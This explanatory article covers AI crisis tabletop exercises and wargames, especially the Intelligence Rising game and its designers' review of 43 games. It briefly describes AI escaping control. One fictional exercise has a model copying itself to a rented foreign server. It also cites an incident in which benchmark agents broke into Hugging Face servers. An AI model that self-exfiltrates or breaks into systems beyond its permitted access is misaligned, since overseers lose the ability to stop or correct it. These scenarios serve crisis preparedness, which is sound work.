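# Tabletop exercises and wargames on AI crises for AI companies and governments

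## What an AI crisis exercise is and how it works

An AI crisis exercise is a rehearsal for an emergency that involves artificial intelligence. People take roles, such as a minister or the head of an AI company, hear about an invented event and decide what to do. Since 2017, researchers, think tanks, governments and AI companies have run such exercises on stolen models, AI-designed viruses, AI systems that escape their operators, and a race between the United States and China. The method is appealing largely because officials have few real cases of this kind to study.

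AI crisis exercises are mainly tabletop exercises or wargames. A tabletop exercise is a discussion in which people in assigned roles decide how to respond to an invented crisis, without moving real people or equipment. Emergency managers use tabletop exercises to prepare for floods and chemical spills. *Exercise Descriptions*, guidance from the US Federal Emergency Management Agency, lists testing plans and rehearsing ideas among the uses of tabletop exercises. In a wargame, players make decisions that change what happens next, usually on opposing sides. Wargaming began with two Prussian officers, a father and son named von Reiswitz, who wrote rules for simulated battles in the 1820s.

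Practitioners disagree about where tabletop exercises end and wargames begin. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Wargaming Handbook* (2017) acknowledges that "wargaming" has no single accepted definition and adopts one centred on the players' decisions. *Open-Ended Wargames with Large Language Models* (Hogan and Brennen, 2024) applies the word to political crises, disasters and technology problems, not only war, and counts most tabletop exercises as wargames. The two definitions above are narrower because what an exercise can show depends partly on whether players only discuss a decision or also have to deal with its results.

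### A ten-minute example

In this fictional exercise, five people sit at a table and play the prime minister, the interior minister, the technology minister, the head of the national cyber agency and the chief executive of an AI company. A sixth person, the facilitator, presents the situation, leads the discussion and, in this exercise, decides what the players' actions achieve. She reads out the scenario, which is the invented situation and timeline that the organisers wrote before play. At 6.40 this morning the company telephoned the government. Based on its logs, the company thinks it more likely than not that a model under test has copied itself to a rented server in another country, but a faulty backup or a thief could have left the same traces. Several hospitals depend on the company's older models.

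A turn is one round of an exercise and covers a set period of fictional time. The first turn here covers six hours, and the players have five minutes to decide what to do in that period. The prime minister wants all the company's models switched off. The technology minister asks what would happen to the hospitals. The players decide to stop the test, leave the hospital service alone, ask the other country to seize the server, and tell the public nothing.

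The facilitator then has to decide what these orders achieve, a step wargamers call adjudication. She rules that the foreign police reach the server and find it wiped. The second turn covers the next two days. A newspaper has the story, and the company has begun to favour the backup explanation. The ministers must choose between a public warning and a denial, still without knowing whether there was ever a copy.

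Play stops after ten minutes, and the players discuss what they did. The *Facilitator / Evaluator Handbook* (2020) from CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, calls for holding this debrief immediately and for notetakers to record who made each decision, what triggered it and how the group reached it. The organisers use those notes to write an after-action report on what the players did and its implications.

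The report might conclude that ministers had no means of attribution, that is, of establishing who or what caused the incident. This would be true, but only because the organisers wrote a scenario without an answer. The silence towards the public and the exemption for the hospitals came from the players. It would also be informative if nobody had asked for a playbook, a response plan written before a crisis that sets out who does what.

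The doubt is realistic enough. *Thumb on the scale* (Epstein, 2026) describes an exercise about a July 2026 incident in which AI agents working on an OpenAI benchmark broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Much of the exercise concerns what investigators could prove afterwards about the agents' intentions.

### The AI terms in the scenarios

The ministers in the example fear a loss of control, in which people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system. A copy of the system on a server that the company does not run would be a small case. In larger cases the system acquires money, computing power or human helpers, and switching off one machine no longer ends the problem.

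If the company had published the model before the crisis, a police raid would have been pointless. Anyone can download the trained parameters of an open-weight model and run them on their own computers. Even if the developer stops offering the model, it cannot withdraw the copies that others already hold.

The chief executive might also have objected that a long halt would let a foreign competitor take the lead. This is an example of race dynamics, the pressures that push companies or states to develop AI faster and less carefully because rivals may get there first. Each side may refuse to slow down alone even if it would prefer that everyone did.

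The rivals often hope to be the first to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at nearly all intellectual tasks. Definitions vary, which causes trouble in play. If players learn only that a country "has AGI", one may picture a very good office worker and another a weapon that decides wars, and they will negotiate on those different assumptions.

### Who decides what happens

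The Ministry of Defence handbook describes four ways to decide the outcome of a move such as the request that foreign police seize the server. In free adjudication, the facilitator or a team of adjudicators relies on professional judgement. In rigid adjudication, a rulebook determines the result. For example, a request to a friendly state might succeed within six hours if a twenty-sided die shows 8 or more. Semi-rigid adjudication starts from the rulebook but lets the adjudicator change or overrule the result. In consensual adjudication, players and adjudicators agree on the outcome.

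Dice can be used with any of these. They let an unlikely failure happen without anyone choosing it, and players cannot blame the facilitator's politics for a bad roll. The handbook treats chance as an essential part of a wargame and warns adjudicators against nudging results towards the average, because this hides how badly a plan does under bad luck.

Organisers can also let a separate panel decide. In one method, which Epstein takes from the wargame designer Mouat, each member privately estimates the chance of success, they all reveal their estimates at once, and the middle estimate becomes the odds for the roll. In an exercise on AI, the spread of estimates can be as useful as the result, because experts may disagree widely about what an escaped model could do.

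Epstein tested how much the choice of method matters by running 378 player actions from nine games through several of these procedures, with AI models as the adjudicators and the dice rolls held fixed. When an adjudicator started from the rulebook's number and could adjust it, a second run reversed 3 to 6 per cent of the outcomes. When it set the odds without that number, a second run reversed 14 to 16 per cent. A panel of four changed 40 of the rulebook's 378 outcomes, but the total number of successes changed by only 8, so the totals alone would have hidden most of the changes. One of the exercise's published findings was based on 15 rulings, and every re-run changed how often that finding appeared.

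Epstein used AI adjudicators and scripted players, and measured whether rulings were consistent, not whether they were correct. Human facilitators may be more or less consistent, but nobody can say which, because few organisers ask a second facilitator to rule on the same moves. Stephen Downes-Martin, a wargaming scholar whom Epstein cites, calls the adjudicator the dominant player because whoever decides the results controls the situation everyone else must respond to.

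### A fixed storyline or an open one

Some exercises need almost no adjudication. FEMA describes a basic tabletop exercise in which the scenario stays constant and the group works through a list of problems. In a more advanced one, messages written in advance change the situation during play. The facilitator of the ten-minute example could have prepared the wiped server and the newspaper story and read them out whatever the ministers did. Many exercises are only partly scripted, with prepared events that arrive on schedule and a facilitator who fits the players' choices around them.

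In the fixed version, every group faces the same problems, so organisers can compare the groups' answers and be sure the discussion reaches the subjects they care about. But it cannot show where a decision leads. If the newspaper gets the story whatever the players do, a report that "secrecy proved unworkable" only repeats the script. In the Ministry of Defence handbook, a "seminar game" is a wargame that proceeds by argument among experts. A structured discussion in which actions have no consequences and nobody opposes the players does not qualify.

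An open course, by contrast, makes it hard to compare groups. Two groups that choose differently in the first turn face different crises in the second, and after three or four turns their crises have little in common.

### Bartels's four types of policy game

In 2020, Elizabeth Bartels, a designer of national security games, sorted policy games into four types by what their organisers want from them. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) summarises the types. According to Hogan and Brennen, they differ in whether the organisers want to understand a problem or address it, and in whether research on the problem is at an early stage or mature. The right-hand column below applies each type to the fictional crisis.

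| Type | What the organisers want | How they might use the escaped-model crisis |
|---|---|---|
| System exploration | Experts' own picture of how a problem works and could develop | Have officials and engineers play it through, and note where their assumptions clash |
| Alternative conditions | The effect of changed circumstances on decisions | Run it with many groups, and tell half of them that the copy is real |
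| Innovation | Options outside current practice | Rule out the existing emergency powers and ask for something else |
| Evaluation | A judgement of players' actions against a standard | Check whether ministers follow the playbook within its time limits |

The types need different designs. One session with a dozen experts can work well as a system exploration, but comparing alternative conditions takes at least two versions of the game and preferably several runs of each. Evaluation needs a standard set before play starts. An organiser who says that a government "is not ready" has made an evaluation claim, and it is fair to ask which standard the players failed to meet and who set it.

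### Finding out, training and persuading

Bartels's scheme covers games that inform policy. People also run exercises to train the players or to persuade someone. Lawfare, a website on law and national security, lists teaching, exploration and analysis as the main uses of wargames, and Hogan and Brennen divide wargames into analytical and educational. Neither list includes persuasion, although it is common.

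An exercise designed for research yields possibilities and explanations. The Ministry of Defence handbook states that a wargame can show that an outcome is plausible but not that it is probable, and that no game will repeat itself exactly. Several runs with different players support firmer conclusions than one. Researchers at the Hoover Institution, a policy centre at Stanford University, consider games useful for understanding the choices that lead to an outcome, not for forecasting it. According to War on the Rocks' *Getting the Most out of Your Wargame*, broad questions tend to produce subjects for later study, while narrow ones more often produce hypotheses.

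A hypothesis that comes out of a game needs to be tested outside it. During the Second World War, a Royal Navy unit used wargames to work out how German submarines attacked convoys at night. The games suggested, correctly, that the submarines slipped in among the supply ships instead of firing from outside the convoy. There is also some evidence that role-play helps with forecasting. *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox, 2020) cites experiments in which people who acted out a conflict together predicted the real decisions much better than people who only imagined themselves in the other side's position. The experimenters knew how those conflicts had ended. Most AI crises have no known outcome yet, so the result applies to them only by analogy.

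An exercise run for training provides evidence about its participants. CISA has evaluators compare what players said with their organisations' existing plans and look for the cause of each departure. This can reveal that a team does not know its own procedure. Finding out whether the team learned anything would take a second test some months later. Avin and colleagues report that most of their players wanted to play again, which is stronger evidence that the game was good than that the players learned from it.

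When an exercise is meant to persuade, the evidence that it worked is its effect on the audience. In 1905 Major General Grierson ran a five-month wargame of a war between Germany and France. The Admiralty had expected to ship the British Army across the Channel in seven days, but in the game it took 34. Sceptics could check the shipping times for themselves. One of the organisers had the results raised in Parliament, and new mobilisation plans followed.

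An article quoted by Lawyers, Guns & Money (2024), a politics blog, recounts that Mike Gallagher, a US congressman, presented a wargame as proof that the United States must "arm Taiwan to the teeth" while his committee was considering military aid for Taiwan. The article adds that conveners can steer results through their choice of players, rules and scenarios. A gripping game can also fail to persuade. Dougherty, in *It's Time to Rethink Our Wargames*, recalls that several exercises before COVID-19 anticipated the pandemic's policy problems, but governments did not prepare in response.

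An exercise can serve two purposes, but it usually serves one of them worse. The Ministry of Defence handbook repeats advice from 1966 by Francis McHugh of the US Naval War College, who thought it better for a game to focus on giving commanders either experience or information. Organisers of AI exercises often want both, and also want to leave officials worried. Wanting to worry officials gives a facilitator a reason to make alarming rulings, such as that the server was empty.

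### A short chronology

Researchers at Oxford and Cambridge began the first free-form role-plays on AI strategy in 2017. Players chose their own roles and could attempt anything they thought of. A game ran for four to eight turns, each representing one or two years. In every turn, players negotiated, took private and public actions, and then heard an update on the state of the world. The facilitator decided the results, sometimes with a random number generator. In one game, three players were the presidents of the United States, China and the European Union, and the facilitator also determined technological progress. It ended in 2035 with unemployment at 17.1 per cent, a Chinese city under preparation on Mars, and an AGI that sources gave a 25 to 75 per cent chance of being safe.

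By early 2020, Avin and colleagues had held more than 30 events, with 3 to 70 participants each. They found it hard to see patterns across games that differed so much, and started work on a research version with set roles and rules. This version grew into Intelligence Rising.

Governments started running cyber exercises on AI in 2024. In 2025 RAND, a US policy research organisation, began a series of AI crisis games in its Day After format. Reports from 2026 describe cabinet-level exercises in Europe and exercises inside AI companies.

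## The rules of Intelligence Rising

Intelligence Rising is a wargame about the race to build advanced AI, although its designers class it as a tabletop exercise. Four teams, two governments and two technology companies, play through roughly a decade of invented history in about four hours.

### From a three-person role-play to an online game

In July 2017 Shahar Avin, a researcher at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), visited the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford and acted out an AI future with Owen Cotton-Barratt and Michael Page, who worked there. It "did not end well", according to CSER's page on the game, *Intelligence Rising*. Avin developed the idea with James Fox and Ross Gruetzemacher over the next two years, but the game still had no fixed rules. The Long-Term Future Fund's *April 2019* (2019) lists a $40,000 grant to Avin for scaling up the role-play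 and bringing new researchers into the field.

The rules came out of a five-day design sprint in Oxford in September 2019. The first structured version had eight players. The United States and China each had a president and a defence chief, while Alphabet (Google's parent company) and Tencent (its Chinese counterpart in the game) each had a chief executive and a head of AI research. A second sprint followed in February 2020. The pandemic then prevented in-person meetings, and by April the designers were testing an online edition on Google Slides and the chat service Discord.

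In-person games resumed in 2022, with players reading the same digital materials on laptops and phones. The core rules of the online edition, described below, barely changed between September 2020 and July 2024. The facilitators later reviewed 43 games from that period.

### What each team has

A team usually has two or three people. *A Strategic Exploration of AI Futures*, the slide deck that introduces players to the online game, lists each team's resources. Teams use hard power for military action, and soft power for persuasion, legislation and attracting researchers. They use cyber power to hack others or defend themselves, and a budget to buy more of everything else. Each of these resources is measured in points, which players commit to the actions they attempt. A team also has AI "talent", a stock of researchers that it can increase by hiring.

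All four teams also share one score, global stability, which is out of 10. The 2019 version instead had a "world chaos" score, which combined many harms from AI, including the chance that excitement about the technology would distract governments from inequality or climate change.

### One turn, in order

A turn covers two game years and takes about half an hour. Each team first meets alone to agree on a strategy, then bargains with the others. A government might offer a company money for a say in its research, or two governments might draft a treaty. In online games, the bargaining takes place in several voice channels at once, which facilitators found harder to follow than bargaining in a single room.

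Each team then chooses two policy actions, with no set list to pick from. A team can try to pass a law, poach a rival's scientists, blockade an island or found an international institute, and the facilitator has to work out what would happen. The limit of two is meant to make attention scarce. For example, a president who uses both actions on a naval crisis has none left for regulating a company.

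Teams decide on research separately from their two policy actions. Every turn, a team must assign all its talent to basic technologies or to the products and capabilities that those technologies make possible. A company therefore advances every turn without using a policy action, while a government that wants to restrain it must use half its policy actions for two years. Players can put their talent into safety work, but they cannot leave it idle.

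A team may keep a policy action or its research plan secret, and the facilitator then resolves it privately. According to the slides, at least one of the two actions must be public. All teams commit before they learn the others' choices, and the facilitator then resolves everything together.

The game resolves actions with several six-sided dice, and each 5 or 6 is a success. In the 2019 version, a team rolled one die for each unit of talent on a project. If one success is enough, a single researcher has a 33 per cent chance, three have 70 per cent and five have 87 per cent, so a company that hoards talent quickly gains a lead. The dice settle only part of a policy action, because someone still has to decide what a successful nationalisation of Alphabet would mean. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*, which the game's three senior facilitators wrote with a colleague,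 acknowledges that the facilitators did not all handle nationalisation the same way.

Every second turn, or every four game years, a dice roll decides a US presidential election, so the American team's president can change in the middle of a negotiation. When teams sign a treaty, the facilitator checks privately whether any of them intends to defect. This lets teams cheat without announcing it to the other teams, but it also reminds players who had not considered cheating that they could.

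### The technology tree

Players discover AI systems on a technology tree, a chart of which advances depend on which earlier ones, rather than inventing their own. The first structured version offered so many research options that some players chose at random or took the first one that looked good enough. The online edition has only two lanes. One covers language and models of how the world works, and the other covers reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error from rewards) in increasingly complex environments.

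Each lane has numbered levels. At the first level of the language lane, a team that develops a "general language model" publishes a paper and gains a point of talent. That unlocks a text-completion product worth a point of budget and automated propaganda, a capability worth a point of soft power. Companies usually get the products, but some applications also bring "concerns", harmful consequences that the designers wrote in advance. Concerns usually fall on governments, and players can try to reduce them through their actions.

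The tree has four levels. The top level is radically transformative AI (RTAI), meaning AI with effects on the scale of the industrial or agricultural revolution. It comes in two forms. AGI in this game is a single system that pursues its own goals. Comprehensive AI services, an idea from the researcher Eric Drexler, is a large collection of specialised systems that together can do as much as AGI.

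### How the game ends

A team can win by developing RTAI safely or by domination, which requires one of its four scores to stay at least 3 points above the next highest for a full turn. Everyone loses if global stability falls to 0 or if a team develops RTAI without sufficient safety measures.

The last of these depends on a safety roll. When a team deploys RTAI, the facilitator sets the odds that the system is safe, taking into account the safety research done so far, and rolls. Facilitators have also differed over how to set these odds, which is a problem because the roll can decide whether a game ends in triumph or catastrophe. The rules include no way for all four teams to win together.

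### What the designers built in

The designers set technological progress faster than their own median forecast. Avin and colleagues explained in 2020 that nobody can convincingly play a politician of 2070, so the technology has to arrive while today's political world is still recognisable. They also argued that fast progress makes the game livelier, and that if transformative AI does come within decades, the people who will have to deal with it need the practice. The designers admitted that experts disagree widely about the timing, and said they pointed out the bias towards fast progress in every debrief.

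The designers also built the game so that companies race ahead and create problems for governments to deal with, unless governments regulate or plan early. They were thinking mainly of the decades it took to make cars safer and the slow response to social media. The assumption is defensible, but it limits what the game can show. Companies outran governments in most of the 43 games, and that result is partly due to the design.

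According to CSER's page, one purpose of the game is to make RTAI and its risks "feel more plausible", especially to policy teams in government and business. In *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*, the designers acknowledge that people who both design and facilitate a game push its stories in particular directions, sometimes without meaning to.

### A session from start to finish

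Gruetzemacher facilitated one online session and later wrote it up with three of its five players. He called it the most interesting and entertaining since the game went online, so it is a better illustration of the rules than of typical play. Two people played the United States, and China, Tencent and Alphabet had one player each.

The China player had played before and knew the others through a training programme called AI Safety Camp. He expected them to be kind and to want a happy ending, and he asked to play China so that he could exploit this. China began with 5 points of cyber power and the United States with 4. From the first turn, he put large resources into secret cyber operations. His first two rolls failed, but the investment still brought recurring gains. In public, he spent 4 points of soft power on asking the Americans to share their AI methods with a responsible partner. Meanwhile,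 Alphabet developed technologies and products and hired more researchers.

The US team wanted a treaty. Talks took about six game years, and at one point they halted after American and Chinese ships sank each other near Taiwan, resuming only when China backed down. The result was the Singapore Agreement, named after the voice channel where most of the bargaining happened. The US would stop Alphabet from advancing AI capabilities, China would do the same with Tencent, and safety research would be free to all. The US players thought this would stop the AI race. Then they realised, with Gruetzemacher's help, that companies no one was playing, such as OpenAI and Sony, would carry on. Tencent and Alphabet spent soft power trying to make them stop.

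An early draft required China to renounce hacking and give up a point of cyber power. When the US team, short of time, asked the China player to post an amended version, he left that line out, and the US team signed without noticing.

China then came close to a winning lead in cyber power. One new capability on the board could have prevented this, but the treaty banned the research. The US team quietly agreed to ignore Alphabet's work on autonomous cyber weapons. Alphabet's player instead put his researchers on human-level decision-making, which unlocked AGI. He reasoned that if anyone was going to build RTAI, it should be Alphabet, because it had the most talent and had done the most safety research. He made the move openly because he had not understood how secret moves worked. This surprised Gruetzemacher, who wrote afterwards that dice should have determined whether Alphabet could hide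 the project.

The US team had already used both its actions. One of its players recalled a two-minute window when he "just sat and pulled [his] hair out". He thought of sending the army into Alphabet only later.

Riots broke out in the United States, and Tom Cotton, a Republican senator, won the presidency. China committed 3 points of hard power to a strike on Alphabet's headquarters in California and 7 points of cyber power to wrecking its servers and blocking an American response. The China player had been considering only anonymous cyberattacks until Gruetzemacher told him in a private call that other countries would condone the use of force. The strike left Alphabet with one unit of talent.

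The US players then offered to submit to Chinese leadership, hoping to avert something worse. Gruetzemacher gave this poor odds under a populist president, and the roll failed. They instead backed Alphabet's attempt at AGI, with one researcher left to roll for, and that also failed. President Cotton launched strategic nuclear weapons at China's technology companies and cyber forces. The strike did not destroy China's cyber power, which was spread too widely, and the China-led coalition kept its decisive lead. China then spent years testing comprehensive AI services before deploying them. Gruetzemacher rolled a ten-sided die, the system proved safe, and China used it to establish communist rule over the world.

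Much of this follows from the victory conditions. A 3-point lead in cyber power wins the game, so stockpiling it in secret was a sound strategy. The risk of losing that way also gave the Americans a reason to break their own treaty. The US player who froze wrote that he should have accepted a Chinese victory as better than a shared defeat, and that he wanted a version of the game that players could win by cooperating. He was also never sure whether he was playing a plausible administration or an altruist who had infiltrated one.

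The China player doubted the game's realism. He thought that real governments would not know so clearly that Alphabet was about to build AGI, and that a few individuals would not have so much control over events. He also expected an American collapse to cause a worldwide recession, while Gruetzemacher had assumed that a nuclear exchange would leave the rest of the world more or less unaffected. The invasion of California is harder to attribute to either the rules or the players, because it required both a player willing to order it and a facilitator who told him that he would get away with it.

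### The policy tree and the current game

In 2023 the designers added a policy tree, based on growing research into how governments could regulate the most advanced AI. The older game listed technologies on cards, but a team that wanted to regulate had to think of its own policy and hope the facilitator found it convincing. The review of the 43 games excludes every session that used the policy tree, so its findings describe the older rules.

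Technology Strategy Roleplay, a charity set up in 2022, now oversees the game. CSER counts five versions: the online and tabletop role-plays, an educational board game, a free-form game for large groups, and another for AI researchers and senior decision-makers. Modeling Cooperation, a group that studies competition between AI developers, builds the software for the charity's workshops.

Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) describes the game as of March 2025, played on a table with cards and dice. It still typically had four teams, but the companies could now be OpenAI or the Chinese AI developer DeepSeek, and a larger group could add a third company. A full game took four to five hours and a shortened one about three. Gruetzemacher said that the team had tried hard to make it even shorter, but "it just doesn't work". He also preferred to play in person because people in online games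 started checking their email.

The charity has since applied the format to more than the race to RTAI. In June 2026, it presented Science 2030, a role-play about the next five years of AI in scientific research, with Google DeepMind and the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency at the SXSW London session *Decision-Making at the Edge* (2026).

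## What players did in 43 games of Intelligence Rising

In the 43 games that the facilitators reviewed, no team that was about to deploy radically transformative AI (RTAI) held it back because of imminent safety concerns, although the facilitators had explicitly offered that choice in almost every game. Their paper, *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (preprint 2024, *Futures* 2025), draws on almost 200 hours of play and also describes constant espionage, broken treaties and attacks on whichever side was about to win.

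### How the facilitators reached their findings

Much of the evidence comes from memory. The team encouraged facilitators to fill in a form after each game, describing its early, middle, late and closing stages and rating eleven themes, such as military threats and competition for researchers, but they did so for only 17 of the 43 games. For about a quarter of the games, the facilitator also wrote a report for the client.

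The recollections came from three facilitators. Avin had facilitated 20 of the games, Fox 19 and Gruetzemacher 15, with some games having more than one facilitator. Alexander Saeri, the only author who was not a facilitator, ran a structured elicitation, which collects experts' judgements separately before they discuss them. He gave each facilitator the forms from their own games. Each then listed answers to three questions: what decision-makers should know about AI over the next ten years, which storylines and strategies kept recurring, and how running the game had changed their own views. Afterwards the three put their answers on virtual sticky notes, grouped them and agreed on labels.

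The separate lists are less independent than they look, because the facilitators had swapped lessons throughout the four years and all three had helped design the game. The three are also similar in age, gender and academic affiliation. The authors acknowledge all of this.

A bigger difficulty is that the study contains few counts. It uses phrases such as "most games", "quite a few games" and "a large minority", and readers can't tell whether "quite a few" means eight or twenty. Years later, facilitators are also more likely to remember a dramatic event, such as a nuclear strike, than a game in which two governments spent the afternoon on a fairly successful safety standard.

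### Who played

Most games had 8 to 12 players, but the five held at conferences of the Effective Altruism movement had 20 to 60 each. Members of that movement try to work out how to do the most good, and they often worry about AI. Existing groups asked to play the other 38 games. Seven of these were for think tanks or NGOs, seven for university courses, six for student groups, six for non-academic training courses and four for AI companies. The rest were for academic groups, insurers and a few others.

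In at least 10 games, more than half the players already worked in AI development or governance, and in another 15, more than half were training to do so. The facilitators think this expertise made the play more realistic. That is plausible for the technology but less obvious for the politics, because governments are not listed as a category of client and most players had presumably never held offices like the ones they were playing. The study's account of how governments behave is therefore based largely on students and AI researchers playing them for four hours.

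### What usually happened

Games tended to start with recruitment and spying. Alphabet might open research hubs in Europe and Africa, for example, and Tencent might recruit through its popular video games. Governments, and sometimes companies, used cyber power to read or sabotage their rivals' research. Some used older methods, such as bribing scientists at foreign companies. In most games, players publicly condemned these tactics while secretly using them.

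The four teams soon formed two blocs. Players on the Chinese government and Chinese company teams often spent most of their turns planning together around one table, though nobody had told them to. The US government had to bargain for the same loyalty, often by offering light regulation, and American companies acted without their government's knowledge far more often than Chinese companies did. Autonomous weapons regularly caused friction. Some American companies refused to build them, but in quite a few games companies agreed in exchange for government resources.

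By the middle of a game, each bloc had usually set up joint organisations, for AI safety or for building more capable systems. Later, China often nationalised its company. The United States more often formed a public-private partnership, in which the company tended to keep the final decision on deployment. Taiwan came up repeatedly because of its chip factories, which were China's main reason for moving against the island in about a third of the most recent games. The loss of chips slowed AI research but didn't stop it, and damaged what trust there was.

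Theft of model weights (a model's trained parameters) or research secrets was among the most common events across all the games, and it mattered most near the end. One bloc often led in AI research while the other led in cyber power, so the second could steal in one move what the first had spent the whole game developing. Even when companies and governments pooled their defences, an attacker with a good dice roll could still succeed. Theft often surprised players who had neglected security. Players could also win outright through cyber power before anyone reached RTAI, but this was infrequent.

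In quite a few games, the bloc that was behind attacked the leading one to stop it from reaching RTAI. It usually used cyber operations, sometimes troops, and in a few games nuclear weapons. According to the facilitators, military conflict never improved the outcome. It destroyed data centres, researchers and safety work, and gave the survivors a reason to hurry. The facilitators also found that a public arms build-up was sometimes less destabilising than a build-up of cyber power, which teams could hide.

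Few games produced a treaty to slow AI down or develop it jointly. When one did, at least one team with a lot of research capacity usually defected. Negotiations that began only in the final turns mostly failed.

Often more than one team reached RTAI on the final turn. Each system needed its own safety roll, and one failure meant a bad ending for everyone. If each system had an 80 per cent chance of being safe, two systems would both be safe 64 per cent of the time, and three would all be safe only 51 per cent of the time. A close race can therefore end in disaster even if every team has been fairly careful.

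Governments, meanwhile, worked on problems from a few years earlier. Some players were still drafting policy on misinformation and data governance while companies were automating jobs on a large scale or approaching RTAI. Governments that acted firmly on AI safety at the start sometimes lost interest in later turns. To illustrate the effect, the facilitators describe global stability falling from a starting score of 7 out of 10 to 2 or 3 by the fourth turn, on a scale where everyone loses at 0. They give no average for the 43 games.

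### Why nobody delayed deployment

Many of the players who declined to wait came from backgrounds where people take AI safety seriously. Those playing companies had often spent much of the game telling governments, including the rival one, how dangerous AI could be, but they typically left their own safety work until RTAI was close. They then rushed to fill the gaps or tried to get governments to pay for the work.

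The patchy records weaken this finding less than most. A facilitator may forget much of the spying in a game from 2021 but would probably remember a team that delayed deployment, especially since all three facilitators think it unacceptable to leave humanity's survival to a dice roll. However, they do not report how many teams faced the decision, and some games ended before any team did. Even if 30 teams had faced it and all had deployed, the true rate of delay among similar players could be as high as about 10 per cent.

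The facilitators also report that pausing AI development before AGI or comprehensive AI services often led to better outcomes and prevented catastrophe, though they say such caution is perhaps less realistic. The two observations are compatible because they concern different moments in the game.

A team that pauses early can put its researchers on safety, which improves the odds of the dice roll when someone eventually deploys. Nobody yet has a system that could win the game, so a short pause gives rivals little advantage. But by the time a team is ready to deploy, a rival may be one turn behind, or about to steal the system or bomb the building it is in. Waiting a full turn would take two game years, and a game lasts only four to six turns, so there may not be another turn.

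The better endings that followed early pauses are weaker evidence for pausing than they seem, because groups that agreed to pause probably cooperated well in general. That cooperation may have improved the endings as much as the pause did.

A team's decision to deploy can depend heavily on how the game is scored. In an example with invented numbers, a team's system has a 60 per cent chance of being safe. Two more years of work would raise this to 90 per cent, but the team would have only a 60 per cent chance of still being in front by then. Its chance of winning is 60 per cent if it deploys now and 54 per cent (0.6 × 0.9) if it waits, so a team that cares only about winning would deploy now.

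If the team values a rival's safe success half as much as its own, and the rival's system also has a 60 per cent chance of being safe, waiting gains another 0.4 × 0.6 × 0.5. Waiting is then worth 0.66, against 0.60 for deploying, so the team waits even though the technology and the odds are the same as before.

The victory conditions in *A Strategic Exploration of AI Futures* push players towards the first calculation, because a team does no better if a rival deploys safely than if the world ends.

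In Gruetzemacher's online session, China tested for years before it deployed, which is close to a delay. By then China could wait because nobody was left to overtake it, as an explanation based on incentives would predict.

Incentives may not fully explain why players deploy. There was no prize, and players sometimes ignored the victory conditions. One of the US players in that session had pursued a treaty early on because he thought cooperation was good. The rules also ask players to act as the real leaders would, so someone who deploys may be doing what they believe a chief executive would do. In that case, the finding measures what people interested in AI risk believe about chief executives, which is worth knowing but isn't evidence that the belief is correct. Players may also deploy because the safety roll ends the game, and after four hours most of them want to see the result.

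If the scoring led players to deploy their systems, a treaty or law that changed what companies gain by being first might change their behaviour too. If players were acting out a stereotype, we can learn little about real companies from the games. Organisers could find out more by running what Bartels calls an alternative conditions game. Half the groups would play with the existing rules, and the other half would win together if every deployed system proved safe. It would be easier to ask the deploying players in private why they went ahead.

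Even then, the decision would differ from a real one in at least one way, because a game with two-year turns can't easily represent a short delay. A real company with doubts about a model can postpone its release by three weeks, run more tests and decide again.

### Which findings the rules produced

The study's table lists 25 recurring trends and identifies the rules or game materials involved in 22 of them. The study does not assess how far each rule caused the trend, but two tests help to estimate this from the table. If a trend would appear even when players did very little, the rules built it in. If it would appear whenever players simply tried to win, the rules rewarded it. Anything the rules neither built in nor rewarded came from the players or from the facilitator's rulings.

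| What happened | Rules or materials involved | What the rules did | What players or facilitators added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governments lagged behind and stability fell | Technology tree, prewritten concerns, stability score | Largely built it in | Players dealt with existing harms and rarely with future ones |
| US policy lurched after elections | Election roll every second turn | Built in the elections | Players decided what a new president would do |
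| Teams spied and stole research | Cyber power, secret actions, victory conditions | Rewarded it | Players chose the targets and the public lies |
| The runner-up attacked the leader | Victory conditions, hard and cyber power | Rewarded it | Players decided how far to escalate |
| Treaty partners defected | Optional defection check | Invited it, by asking each team in secret | Players decided whether to cheat |
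| Companies left safety until last | Victory conditions, research progress, safety roll | Rewarded speed, but also punished unsafe systems | Players turned down an explicit offer to wait |
| Teams formed national blocs | Choice of teams | Made it easy, with a government and a company from each country | Players merged their planning unprompted |
| China nationalised companies more easily | None named | Nothing in the written rules | Facilitators made American attempts pass extra checks |
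| China acted more cautiously than the US | None named | Gave only the US elections | Players relied on their own idea of China |

The slowness of governments is the clearest example of a result built into the game. Companies' discoveries bring new harms by default, so stability falls if a government does nothing.

The players themselves rarely acted early, and their policies lacked imagination. The facilitators conclude that governments need outside experts from an early stage. This may be good advice, but the introductory slides give teams ten minutes in the first round to get into character, devise a strategy, choose two actions and assign their researchers. Amateurs would produce unimaginative policy in that time even if real ministries do not.

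The facilitators found that when an election replaced a Democratic president with a Republican, the change was usually very disruptive to trust and agreements. The extent of the disruption depended on how the players portrayed the new president, and the facilitators said that even US citizens were not good at switching from one party's president to the other's. In March 2025, Gruetzemacher told Axios that race conditions were "very sensitive to changes of power in the United States", and that this was happening in reality. He may well have been right about real events, but the game is poor evidence for it because the players were improvising a Republican president after a dice roll.

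The defection check probably also affects how often players cheat. It reminds them that they can, and the facilitator tells teams how easy cheating would be, based on how much work went into verification. This gives players a reason to negotiate inspections, which is a sensible lesson, but it means the frequency of cheating partly reflects the facilitator's estimate of how well inspections work.

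A blank in the paper's table does not mean that players acted freely, as nationalisation shows. When an American government tried to take over a company, facilitators typically required an additional roll for resistance in Congress or a challenge in the courts. Chinese governments had an easier time. The facilitators then observed that nationalisation was more robust in China, and that nationalisation together with international agreements gave the best chance of solving the coordination problem. They recommend that governments explore nationalisation early, and say that the United States may need to prepare new legislation for it. Their view of American and Chinese politics is reasonable, but they built it into the games through their rulings and then reported it as a finding.

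The four-team format similarly affects another of the study's main conclusions, that a handful of companies and states hold most of the power over AI's future. The game had no other teams whose play could contradict it. The facilitators did try other kinds of team in the early free-form games and found that those without advanced AI research, or direct authority over it, hardly affected the outcome. They also concede that the game handled start-ups badly, introducing them as outside shocks while in reality companies such as OpenAI were taking the lead.

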